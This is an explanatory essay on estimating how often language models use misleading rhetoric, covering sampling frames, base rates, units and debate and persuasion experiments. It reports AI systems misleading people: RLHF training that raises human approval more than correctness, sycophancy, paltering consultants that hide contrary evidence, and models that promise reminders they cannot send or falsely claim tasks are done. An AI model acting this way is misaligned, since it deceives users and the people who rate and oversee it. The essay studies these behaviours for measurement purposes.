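# How often do language models use misleading rhetoric? Sampling frames and base rates

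## What is counted, and why the source of the outputs matters

Misleading rhetoric is wording that leaves a reader with a false belief, or with more confidence than the evidence supports, whether or not any single statement in it is false. People use it, and so do large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to produce text from large collections of human writing. How often the models use it is harder to determine than the published percentages suggest, because researchers count different kinds of wording and collect outputs from different sources, including staged debates, test questions, invented sales conversations, and records of what people asked a chatbot.

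The question arose from how developers train these models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to imitate the ratings, and developers adjust the first model to score well, so an answer that only sounds right can score as high as one that is right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that this training raised human approval of answers by between 6 and 14 percentage points while barely raising their correctness. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and argue, in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that bugs account for much of this result. In the reading task, the model usually saw too little of the story to answer the question about it. When they fixed this in one setting and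 used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests on human readers, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) raises the related concern that training may increase sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, because the preference data favour agreeable answers.

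### Four tactics

Liang, Hu and colleagues, in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), give the most usable list of things to count. They adapted it from work on human bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk by someone who does not care whether it is true, and they had a judge model (a language model that labels outputs) look for four tactics:

- Empty rhetoric is fluent, persuasive-sounding text with nothing in it that a reader could check or act on. Their example is a sales line about a red car that "combines style, charm, and adventure".
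- Paltering misleads with statements that are literally true, by leaving out what matters. A chatbot pitching an investment fund mentions its strong past returns and omits the high risks.
- Weasel words are vague qualifiers and anonymous authorities that let a sentence sound informative without committing to anything: studies suggest that the product may help in some cases.
- Unverified claims are confident assertions without evidence. A shopping chatbot lists a quick-start button for a microwave oven whose product data leave that feature unspecified.

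A count of these tactics can differ from a count of misleading outputs. Liang and colleagues told the judge model to treat qualifiers such as "some", "might" and "could" as signs of weasel words, but when the evidence for a product is mixed, "may help in some cases" is honest. An unverified claim can also be true. The tactics also differ in how much they harm the reader. The same researchers measured how each tactic related to the outcomes of buyers' decisions in a simulated shop. After RLHF, paltering was associated with the largest loss (a coefficient of −0.89 on their measure of utility) and unverified claims with a smaller one (−0.53), while empty rhetoric and weasel words had no significant effect. One response can contain several tactics, so adding the four percentages would count some responses more than once.

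*Machine Bullshit* defines paltering partly by an intention to mislead, as most people would. But scholars disagree about whether language models have beliefs or intentions at all, as Jones and Bergen (2024) point out in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, their review of research on persuasion by these models. A definition based only on the effect on the reader avoids this dispute, but Jones and Bergen also note that it groups systems that produce falsehoods haphazardly with systems that produce them selectively, when instructions or rewards favour them.

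### Misleading and mistaken

Plain error is different from misleading rhetoric. A model can state a wrong answer plainly and omit nothing, and a reader who looks up the fact has then found the whole problem. It can also give a right answer and oversell it, for instance by presenting a decent savings account as the obvious choice for everybody. A rough test is to correct every false fact in the response and read it again. The problem was error if the response now gives a fair picture, and rhetoric if the picture is still slanted.

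Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, coded false and misleading statements separately in conversations between participants and a persuader, usually a language model. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real billiard ball. Models arguing for the correct answer repeatedly said Mount Everest would be about 0.15 mm high on the shrunken globe, when the right figure is around 0.04 mm. This is a factual error in support of a correct answer, and no tactic on the list describes it well. Misleading statements seldom appeared without false ones, though, doing so in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. The persuaders, both human and machine, were instructed to win the other person over, so the two kinds of statement may overlap less in other settings.

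Liang and colleagues try to distinguish error from indifference by comparing the probability a model assigns to a statement in a multiple-choice query with whether it asserts that statement to a user. Their Bullshit Index is one minus the absolute value of the correlation between the two. The index is near 0 if a model's assertions follow its probabilities, even when those are mistaken, and near 1 if the two are unrelated. It is also near 0 if the model systematically asserts the opposite of what its probabilities favour, so the sign of the correlation matters too. Because the index describes a model across many answers and does not classify single outputs as misleading or not, it cannot be used to measure prevalence, meaning the share of a defined set of outputs that show a behaviour.

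### A survey of cyclists

The terms for describing such shares come from survey research and are easiest to learn from an everyday survey. Suppose a town council wants to know what share of the town's adults cycled last week. In this invented example, the town has 40,000 adults and 4,000 of them cycled, so the true share is 10%.

Those 40,000 adults are the target population, the set that the claim is about. The council has no list of them, so it draws its sample from the local gym's membership list, which includes 5,000 of the town's adults. The gym's list is the sampling frame, the set from which the sample comes. Gym members tend to be active, and 2,000 of the 5,000 cycled. A random sample from the list will therefore give a figure near 40%, and a larger sample will only bring the figure closer to 40%.

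The gap of 30 percentage points is coverage error, the error that arises when a frame leaves out or over-represents parts of the target population. When the frame is simply an incomplete list of the population, as here, its size follows from two quantities:

coverage error = (share of the population missing from the frame) × (rate in the frame − rate among the missing)

In the invented town, the list omits 35,000 of the 40,000 adults (87.5%), and 2,000 of those 35,000 (about 5.7%) cycled. The formula gives an error of 0.875 × (40% − 5.7%), which is 30 points. The error disappears if the list covers everybody, or if the people missing from it cycle at the same rate as the people on it. A larger sample would not reduce the error, because sample size is not in the formula.

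The 40% is a correct prevalence for gym members, but the council wanted the base rate. For language models, the base rate is the prevalence in ordinary use, before anyone has selected outputs for difficulty, error or risk. The target population might be all assistant turns of one product in one month, where a turn is one message by the user or one response by the assistant.

AI developers also test their models on prompts that don't represent ordinary use. OpenAI's reports on new models include results on "Challenging Prompts", real user prompts that the company kept because earlier models had misbehaved on them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, describes the usual pre-release tests as a mix of synthetic, handwritten and real prompts chosen to be difficult, severe or adversarial. The study supports such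 tests because a failure that is rare in use may still be serious enough to look for. But it criticizes the results as a poor guide to how often the failure will occur once the model is in use.

### Where the outputs come from

Studies of misleading rhetoric draw on four sources of outputs, and in each a different party decides what gets in.

- In debates between models, the organisers assign each side an answer to defend, so with two answers and one of them correct, half of the advocates must argue for something false.
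- In experiments that prompt a model to argue for a particular answer, the researchers set the share of conversations in which that answer is wrong.
- In benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or constructed scenarios, the benchmark's authors write or choose every prompt.
- In usage logs, which are records of conversations that people had with a model for their own purposes, the users decide by what they ask, and the company or collector then decides whose conversations to keep.

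Debates and assigned answers both yield elicited outputs, produced because the prompt told the model to argue for a position. The overall rate of misleading statements then depends on how often researchers assign a false answer. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, models made misleading statements in 68% of the conversations in which they argued for a false answer and 5% of those in which they argued for a true one. About half of the conversations involved a false answer, and the overall rate was 37%. If only one conversation in ten had involved a false answer and the models had behaved the same way, the overall rate would have been 0.1 × 68% + 0.9 × 5%, or about 11%. Neither figure estimates a base rate, because people who use a chatbot to settle a question do not normally tell it to defend a wrong answer.

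Selection is harder to see in benchmarks, because each question may look like something a user could ask. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied promises that a chatbot cannot keep, such as offering to remind the user tomorrow when it runs only when the user writes. This behaviour is not one of the four tactics, but it does leave the user with a false belief. Four small open-weight models, given no tools and no description of their limits, failed in 45.9% of responses, a figure that also includes false reports of having already done the task. The researchers had searched two public chat logs for suitable test requests but rejected every candidate on review, because people there asked for text and hardly ever for a later action. So they took 140 of their 293 requests from voice-assistant commands and customer-support data and wrote the other 153 from templates.

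Their 45.9% is a sound estimate of how these models behave when somebody asks for a reminder. Calculating a base rate would also require knowing how often people ask. The search of the chat logs found nothing, which suggests that people rarely asked, at least in those logs.

*Machine Bullshit* involves a stronger kind of selection. Many of its scenarios give the model both a motive to mislead and a fact worth hiding, as when a car salesperson's assistant has to describe a used car with engine misfires. Such scenarios can show whether a model will palter when it has an opening, but they were not designed to measure how many real conversations offer one.

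Usage logs come closest to ordinary use because nobody wrote the prompts for a study, but they are still a sampling frame. For most of their analyses, Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and they excluded business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, traffic from outside software that calls the models directly, and any conversation with an attached file. Their rates, some as low as a few per 100,000 responses, therefore describe only that filtered part of the traffic. They don't cover conversations where people upload contracts to check for misleading wording, or where companies deploy the model as a sales assistant.

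Interpreting a published percentage therefore requires knowing what it is a percentage of. For example, Liang and colleagues found weasel words in 91% of GPT-4o-mini's responses to one category of political prompts, namely bad-faith prompts about 17 American conspiracy theories. A second language model labeled the weasel words.

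## Stating the quantity: unit, condition and denominator

A rate of misleading rhetoric is a fraction, and researchers need to define its numerator and denominator before they collect outputs. A full definition specifies the model and version, the product, the period, the unit to count (a claim, a turn, a conversation or a user), the behaviour, and any condition that a unit must meet to be counted. For example, "GPT-5.4 misleads people 0.25% of the time" omits the product, the period, the unit and any condition.

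A figure of that size does exist with the details attached. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 concealed uncertainty in 246.8 of every 100,000 assistant turns in ChatGPT, or about 0.25%. Their description of the measurement fills in each part:

| Part | What the 0.25% refers to |
|---|---|
| Model and version | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Product | ChatGPT, for people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models; no business, employee or temporary chats and no attached files |
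| Period | 12 to 26 March 2026 |
| Unit | One assistant turn, the last in each sampled conversation |
| Behaviour | Presenting uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete |
| Labeller | GPT-5 Thinking with a fixed prompt, reading the model's reasoning as well as its answer |
| Further condition | None |

The study covers concealed uncertainty, which gives readers unearned confidence, but it has no category for paltering or empty rhetoric, so its 0.25% figure doesn't measure all misleading wording in this traffic.

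The product matters because people rarely use a model on its own. In its safety report *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, OpenAI estimates how often the model itself will produce disallowed content, and expects lower rates in the product, where other safeguards also act. The period also matters, since a rate from one fortnight may not hold for the next. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates of misbehaviour for earlier GPT-5 models, and found that the rate for the median category varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models. OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during those weeks, so the variation doesn't all come from users.

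### Claims, turns, conversations and users

OpenAI's figures on factual errors, a different behaviour from misleading rhetoric, show how the choice of unit can affect a comparison. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 12.7% of the claims made by o3 were incorrect, against 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking, which is nearly three times the rate. It also reports that 22.0% of o3's responses contained at least one major incorrect claim, against 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking, which is more than four times the rate. The second measure counts only major errors, so the change of unit may not explain all of the difference between the two ratios.

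The gap between two models can also shrink when the unit gets larger. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reports that the model's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, while its full responses were only 18% less likely to contain any error. If a response goes from three false claims to two, it improves by a third when we count claims but not at all when we count responses with errors. Both percentages are conditional on prompts where users had flagged factual errors, so they don't give an error rate for ordinary prompts.

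Counting users usually produces a larger percentage than counting messages, because a person who sends dozens of messages in a week is counted if just one of them qualifies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but 0.07% of the users active in a given week do. For suicidal thoughts, the estimates are 0.05% of messages and 0.15% of users. The figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs, so the threefold difference does not measure the effect of changing the unit alone.

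For misleading rhetoric, the turn is usually the best unit to start from. Claims work badly for paltering because the investment pitch that omits the risks may contain no false claims, and would then count as zero. Conversations suit a different purpose, because if the user asks about risk in the next message and gets a full answer, the first response was misleading but the conversation as a whole may not have been. A count of users measures how many people came across the behaviour, and it depends heavily on how much each of them uses the product.

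### Right answers, wrong answers and everything else

A model can mislead with a wrong answer or with a correct one. Let M stand for misleading rhetoric, W for a wrong answer and C for a correct one, and write P(M|W) for the probability of M given W, which is the share of wrong answers that are misleading. If every answer is either wrong or correct, the misleading answers fall into two groups that don't overlap:

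P(M) = P(M and W) + P(M and C)

The share of answers that are both wrong and misleading equals the share that are wrong, multiplied by the share of those that mislead. The same holds for correct answers, so

P(M) = P(W)P(M|W) + P(C)P(M|C)

This requires a rule for answers that are partly right. Researchers can count them in W or C, or add a third term for them. Refusals and answers such as "I don't know" also need a rule.

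Suppose a model gives 10,000 factual answers and gets 8% of them wrong. Of the wrong answers, 30% are also misleading, compared with 2% of the correct answers. That makes 240 misleading answers among the 800 wrong ones and 184 among the 9,200 correct ones, for a total of 424, or 4.2% of factual answers. A study that examined only wrong answers would miss the 184 misleading correct answers, which make up 43% of all the misleading ones because the model is right far more often than it is wrong.

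People also ask chatbots to draft letters, fix code or invent stories. Suppose the 10,000 factual answers make up 40% of this model's 25,000 turns, and 0.5% of the other 15,000 turns are misleading. Those 75 cases bring the total to 499 in 25,000, or 2.0% of all turns. This rate is a weighted average, and the same calculation works for any other division of the traffic, such as by topic.

Suppose the same invented model takes a benchmark so hard that it gets half the questions wrong. If 30% of its wrong answers and 2% of its correct ones are still misleading, the rate on the benchmark is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 2%, or 16%. That is eight times the rate for all turns, even though the rates for wrong and correct answers are unchanged. The rate on a real benchmark can differ further, since hard questions may also change how a model words its wrong answers.

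A condition can also remove outputs from the denominator in a way that is easy to miss. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied how people react to chatbots' answers in two public collections of conversations, ShareChat and WildChat. An exchange qualified if the user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of qualifying exchanges. About a quarter of the exchanges didn't qualify. Across all exchanges, the rate works out at 21.6%. The data didn't include responses that got no reply. That restriction suits a study of replies, but it would be awkward in a study of misleading rhetoric, because a user convinced by a misleading answer may have no reason to write back.

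In some experiments, researchers tell a model to defend a wrong answer. If D is that instruction, P(M|D) is the share of the resulting outputs that mislead, and it is not an estimate of P(M|W). In W, the model was trying to answer and got it wrong, often because the training data favoured the wrong answer, whereas in D it may well be able to produce the right answer but has been told to persuade the reader of another one. Ordinary wrong answers are also concentrated on questions that the model finds hard, while in an experiment the researchers choose which questions get a false answer. So the 68% that Jones and colleagues found for models arguing for false answers can't replace the invented 30% in the formula. It probably overstates P(M|W), but we can't tell by how much because the experiment has no group of spontaneous wrong answers for comparison.

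### From turns to conversations

A rate of 0.25% a turn sounds negligible, and a reader may reasonably ask how often a whole conversation contains at least one case. If the turns are independent, meaning that a case in one turn makes a case in another neither more nor less likely, the chance that none of *n* turns is misleading is (1 − p) multiplied by itself *n* times, where *p* is the rate per turn. The share of conversations with at least one case is therefore

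1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For ten turns at 0.25%, this gives 2.5%.

Turns in a real conversation are seldom independent. Imagine 10,000 conversations of ten assistant turns each, again with invented numbers. At 0.25% there are 250 misleading turns among the 100,000. If no two of them share a conversation, they affect 250 conversations, or 2.5%. If each affected conversation contains five, they affect only 50 conversations, or 0.5%. In the extreme case, where every turn of an affected conversation is misleading, the share falls to 0.25%. In general,

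share of conversations affected = (average turns per conversation × rate per turn) ÷ (average number of cases in an affected conversation)

The share of conversations affected can't exceed the rate per turn multiplied by the average number of turns in a conversation, because each affected conversation contains at least one case. This limit holds whether or not the turns are independent. In the data that Biswas and Lin analysed, conversations averaged 6.9 exchanges in ShareChat and 3.3 in WildChat. A rate of 0.25% a turn would therefore give limits of about 1.7% and 0.8%, or slightly more if we included the responses that nobody answered.

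Misleading turns can cluster within conversations for two reasons. Some conversations give the model more occasions to mislead, as when a person asks a chatbot to compare ten products in a row. An early misleading turn can also lead to later ones, because the model generates each response from the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier overstatement. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark of medical conversations built from real patients' questions, tests for this second process by measuring whether a wrong answer at one turn raises the risk of another at the next. The two causes are easy to confuse. Biswas and Lin found that users' checking and disputing seemed to persist from turn to turn, but the persistence became much smaller once they accounted for differences between conversations. They studied users' behavior, but a study of misleading turns would face the same difficulty.

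The error rate also depends on whether it is counted per claim or per response. OpenAI's figures for o3 imply nearly nine claims per response, 12.7% of them incorrect. If those errors were independent, about 70% of responses would contain at least one. OpenAI found a major error in 22% of responses. Much of the gap may come from counting only major errors, and some may come from errors clustering in the same responses, but the published figures don't separate the two effects.

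Clustering leaves the rate per turn where it was, but it makes an estimate of that rate less precise. Twenty turns from one conversation about a used car tell us less than single turns from twenty conversations. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, measured how strongly neighbouring turns resemble each other in 202 conversations with chatbots, using the correlation ρ between a feature's value in one turn and its value in the turn before. He then calculated how many independent observations the data were worth:

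effective sample size = n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

For features of vocabulary and structure, ρ averaged 0.50, so 11,639 pairs of turns carried about as much information as 3,880 independent ones. A margin of error calculated from the full number would be too narrow by a factor of about 1.7. The correlation ranged from 0.057 to 0.928 across features, and all the conversations came from five German-speaking users, so 0.50 is not a safe estimate for misleading rhetoric. The formula also assumes that each turn depends directly only on the one before it.

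Williams and colleagues avoided most of this by grading one turn per conversation. As a result, their 0.25% gives no information about clustering, and converting it into an exact share of conversations would require grading more turns from each.

### Reversing a condition

P(M|W) is the share of wrong answers that mislead. P(W|M), with the condition reversed, is the share of misleading answers that are wrong. In the invented traffic, the first is 30% and the second is 240 out of 424, or 57%. On the invented benchmark, the first is still 30%, but the second rises to 94% because a larger share of the answers are wrong. P(W|M) therefore depends on the error rate in the test, even though it may look like a fact about the model or its readers.

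In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people with a high-school education to judge a model's answers to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and paid them a bonus for each correct judgement. Five groups of 25 people saw different material: the answer alone, the answer with the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of that trace, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. The researchers made sure that four of the eight answers each person judged were wrong.

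The study defines false trust as the chance that an answer is wrong, given that the user judged it correct. It also reports the chance that a user judges an answer correct, given that it is wrong. The two are easy to confuse because they differ only in which event is the condition. The last column below shows false trust recalculated for a hypothetical model that is wrong 8% of the time.

| What participants saw | Wrong answers that they judged correct | False trust, with half the answers wrong | False trust, with 8% wrong (calculated) |
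|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 54.2% | 47.3% | 7.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 54.0% | 41.9% | 5.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 51.0% | 43.6% | 6.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 58.0% | 43.9% | 6.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 46.9% | 40.9% | 5.7% |

The same kind of decomposition gives the share of accepted answers that would be wrong at an error rate of 8%. With the one-sided argument, participants accepted 58.0% of wrong answers and 74.0% of correct ones. Accepted wrong answers would therefore make up 0.08 × 58.0% of all answers, and all accepted answers would make up 0.08 × 58.0% + 0.92 × 74.0%. Dividing the first by the second shows that 6.4% of accepted answers would be wrong. This assumes that people would accept answers from a more reliable model at the same rates, but they might learn to accept more.

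The two measures also lead to opposite conclusions about whether the one-sided argument does harm. Participants who read the argument accepted more of the wrong answers than those who saw the answer alone (58.0% against 54.2%), but their false trust was lower (43.9% against 47.3%). The argument raised acceptance of correct answers by much more, from 60.4% to 74.0%, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of what they accepted. Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations increased false trust over the baseline, but by their own definition the baseline group had the highest false trust of the five groups. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the four-point rise in accepted wrong answers could also easily be chance.

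Neither measure gives a rate of misleading rhetoric, because both count readers' judgements rather than classify the wording. The group that saw only an answer, with no explanation to mislead them, still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

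## Debates and prompts that assign a wrong answer

Debate between models began as a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions their supervisors can't answer. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested having two systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Testing this idea requires one side to argue for the wrong answer, so researchers instruct a model to do so. Persuasion researchers give similar instructions to find out how easily a chatbot can lead people to a false conclusion.

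### How researchers produce the arguments

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate with models of the time, such as GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1. They produced the arguments in five steps:

1. They selected questions about science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). Every reader with unlimited time had answered these questions correctly, but fewer than half of the readers who had only 45 seconds with the story did.
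2. They cut the four possible answers to two: the correct one and the wrong one that readers had rated the best distractor.
3. They assigned an answer to each model. In a debate, two models defended opposing answers over three rounds. In a consultancy, one model defended a single answer to a judge who asked questions, and it had no opponent.
4. They gave both sides the same instructions, apart from the answer to defend.
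5. For their main comparison, they had the model write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive.

The judges never saw the story. They saw the arguments, in which a program had marked the quotations that matched the text exactly.

Half of the advocates in both formats defended a wrong answer, because the researchers ran every consultancy once for each answer. In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues set that share at 0% for one group of participants, 50% for another and 100% for a third, during the first four of each person's five conversations.

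The instructions also give a model little room to abandon its assigned answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) told their debaters, all copies of Claude Opus 4.5, that "winning the game is the primary objective" and that "you are not allowed to concede". Each debater also had to keep to an assigned general view "even if it conflicts with your prior knowledge". In a debate about supersonic aircraft, for example, the debater defending a false statement about American policy in the 1970s had to reason throughout from the claim that such aircraft had never existed.

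Researchers forbid concessions because models tend to concede when defending a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues found that models often did so even when the prompt told them not to, and that one small change to the consultant's prompt led to concessions on an additional 3% of the questions. They chose tempting wrong answers partly for this reason. A long story contains many passages that can seem to support a wrong answer, whereas on tests of general knowledge or mathematics the models often couldn't build a persuasive case for one and conceded. Carro and colleagues' rule about keeping to a general view was meant to prevent a less obvious form of the problem, in which two debaters trained to be truthful drift towards the same position and express it in different words.

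These outputs are therefore selected in several ways before anyone counts the misleading rhetoric in them. The questions have a wrong answer that is easy to defend, the reader can't look up the evidence, and the researchers have revised the prompts until the models stay in role.

### How judges respond

In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, people who saw only the question and the two answers chose correctly 60% of the time. This rose to 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. Model judges' accuracy rose from 48% to 54% with a consultant and to 76% with a debate.

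Carro and colleagues asked 507 people, divided among five arrangements, to choose between a true and a false statement on an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic, once before the arguments and once after. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy left accuracy roughly unchanged, at 51.25% before and 48.75% after, but made people more confident.

The results for model judges were mixed. When the researchers gave the judges no prior belief to adopt, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that most of their model judges had little to gain from debate because the relevant facts were probably in their training data. The model judges in the earlier experiment had no access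 to the story and started near 50% accuracy.

A person who asks a chatbot a question is much like the judge in a consultancy, because no opponent points out what the answer omits. Judges' accuracy in debates is therefore a poor guide to how well people would handle misleading answers in ordinary use.

Jones and colleagues studied this one-adviser arrangement over repeated conversations. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an assistant before answering again. The researchers wrote the questions to be hard, and students in a trial run got 47% right, about the same as guessing between two options. When participants learned after each conversation whether they had answered correctly, they trusted consistently right assistants 67% of the time and consistently wrong ones 21% of the time. Without that feedback,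 a consistently wrong assistant persuaded participants 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38% of the time, though the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive. Researchers therefore can't use people's acceptance of an answer to label it as sound.

Comparing the model with human persuaders helps show how much of this effect is due to the model. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 888 people take a quiz of ten two-option questions, with a reward for correct answers. Some took it alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant who earned money for succeeding. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to push the right or wrong answer, and only the persuader knew which. The table gives compliance, the share of questions on which the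 quiz taker chose the answer the persuader was pushing. The last row recalculates compliance for a hypothetical quiz with fewer deceptive questions.

| Questions counted | Compliance with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Compliance with paid humans |
|---|---|---|
| Persuader pushed the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Persuader pushed the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| All questions, about half of them deceptive | 67.5% | 59.9% |
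| All questions, if one in ten were deceptive (calculated) | 84.3% | 80.2% |

The model's lead over human persuaders was about three times as large when they were arguing for a wrong answer. Its overall lead of 7.6 points therefore depends on the even split between right and wrong answers, and would shrink to about 4 points if persuaders argued for a wrong answer on only one question in ten.

Some quiz takers would have chosen the wrong answer anyway, so compliance alone also doesn't measure harm. Liu and colleagues therefore included a group that took the quiz alone. Compared with that group, people who talked to Claude were more accurate when it argued for right answers and less accurate when it argued for wrong ones. Claude's influence weakened over the ten questions, but the human persuaders' influence did not.

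The results of these experiments differ on how much it helps an advocate to defend the correct answer. Khan and colleagues found that debaters were more persuasive when defending the correct answer, and that this advantage grew as the debaters became more skilled. But when the researchers selected harder for persuasiveness in consultants, who argue without an opponent, those defending the wrong answer gained more than those defending the correct one, and judges became less accurate. Jones and colleagues, whose assistants also had no opponent, found an advantage for true claims only when participants were already very confident of their own answer.

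Checkable evidence probably accounts for part of the advantage in debates. When Khan and colleagues removed the system for verifying quotations, advocates of wrong answers could lie more easily and judges made more mistakes.

### Which tactics appear under instruction

Khan and colleagues read the transcripts behind all of the human judges' wrong judgements. In 74% of the wrong judgements after a consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant. The consultants quoted passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and avoided those that refuted it, often even when the judge asked for contrary evidence. This is paltering, because the quotations can be genuine while the omission misleads. In 14% of the wrong judgements after a consultancy, the judge went along with a consultant who had offered no plausible evidence.

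The researchers also counted quotations in debates. They called a quotation verified if it matched the story word for word, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and unverified if it didn't. Most of GPT-4-Turbo's quotations were verified, and it had a notably smaller proportion of unverified quotations than the other models. The Claude models quoted most often, but in shorter snippets. Weaker debaters invented more quotations, which the researchers detected by looking for quotations longer than seven words that resembled nothing in the story. For each model, selecting the best of several drafts increased the average number of verified quotations.

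These figures are not rates of misleading rhetoric. An unverified quotation may contain a trivial slip, or may be accurate but lack the tags that the program looked for. A verified quotation may come from a consultant who is hiding the next paragraph. Judges were also told to trust only verified quotations, so quoting accurately helped debaters win on either side. The more persuasive debaters quoted more accurately, so a researcher who treated accurate quotation as a sign of honesty would also rate them as more honest.

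Other experiments link persuasion to tone. Liu and colleagues analysed their persuaders' language and suggest that the model did better than people because it expressed more conviction. Among the strategies that Jones and colleagues examined, flattering the other person was most strongly associated with success. Neither finding comes from an experiment that varied the tactic itself, so something that accompanied conviction or flattery may have persuaded people instead.

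The prompt can also ask for rhetoric directly. Carro and colleagues asked their debaters for "persuasive rhetoric" along with logical reasoning. A high rate of rhetoric in the transcripts would show that the model follows this instruction, but it would be little evidence of how the model writes in response to ordinary requests, such as help with a tax form.

Outputs from prompts that assign a wrong answer are much stronger evidence of what a model can do than of how often it does it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led more people to wrong answers than paid human persuaders did, so it was able to mislead people, however often it did so in ordinary use. When a model fails to mislead people after being told to, that is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because a different prompt or more drafts might have worked. Khan and colleagues made GPT-4-Turbo more persuasive just by choosing from more drafts,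 and the gains levelled off only beyond 16.

### Persuading people of something true

A model instructed to persuade doesn't necessarily make misleading claims. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) instructed GPT-4 Turbo to talk people out of conspiracy theories they believed. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true (99.2%), one misleading (0.8%) and none false.

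Like the debaters, the model in this study had the explicit goal of changing somebody's mind, but most of the available evidence supported its side, so it could win with accurate information. Jones and Bergen report that the researchers partly credit its success to its familiarity with obscure versions of the theories and with common counterarguments. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, models made misleading statements in only 5% of the conversations in which they argued for a true answer. Both results suggest that the assigned side matters more than the instruction to persuade.

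The 0.8% figure comes from one misleading claim among 128, which is compatible with a true rate as high as about 4% if the claims were a random sample. It is a share of single claims, so it can't be compared directly with the 5% of conversations, and it would miss paltering (misleading people with true statements). Here, though, leaving out the other side's evidence would usually have done little harm, because the evidence for most conspiracy theories is weak.

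### Do these rates set an upper bound on ordinary use?

The rate of misleading rhetoric when models are assigned wrong answers might be an upper bound on the base rate, but not an estimate of it. The argument is that a model told to mislead should do so at least as often as the same model without that instruction.

For a single simple question, it is reasonable to treat the rate of misleading answers under an instruction to defend a wrong answer as a ceiling. A model that normally gives Canberra as the capital of Australia will surely mislead more people about it when the prompt tells it to argue for Sydney. Extending the argument to all ordinary use requires the much stronger assumption that ordinary conversations lead to misleading wording no more often, on average, than the instruction does. The argument also requires that the instruction be to defend something false, so the 0.8% from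 the conspiracy conversations should not be taken as a ceiling on how often chatbots mislead people.

Refusals are one way for the assumption to fail. If refusing or conceding doesn't count as misleading, the rate under instruction is a product:

rate under instruction = (share of prompts on which the model plays along) × (share of those outputs that mislead)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses 90 of 100 instructions to defend a false answer and misleads in 7 of the other 10, so it misleads on 7% of all the instructions. A shop then uses the same model to write 100 product descriptions, and 12 of them omit a known defect. The rate in this use is 12%, which is above the supposed upper limit of 7%. The model had nothing to refuse here, because the shop never asked for anything false.

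How researchers treat refusals can also change the ceiling. If they drop the 90 refusals from the denominator, the rate in the same invented experiment rises from 7% to 70%. Khan and colleagues faced a mild version of this problem when Claude 2.1 occasionally refused, on ethical grounds, to improve an argument after criticism. They used its earlier draft instead.

Real conversations may also contain triggers that the experimental prompts lack. Jones and Bergen list three possible origins of deceptive-looking behaviour in a model: examples in its training text, rewards during later training, and instructions in the prompt. An assigned wrong answer mainly tests the effect of instructions. A habit that comes from rewards may need a different trigger, such as a user who is plainly proud of a weak business plan and asks for the model's opinion. Some behaviours can't occur in a debate. The small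 models that Tang and colleagues tested often promised reminders they could not send, but a question about billiard balls gives a model no reason to promise a reminder. Prompts that developers have saved from past failures contain triggers of this kind, though they are a selected sample too.

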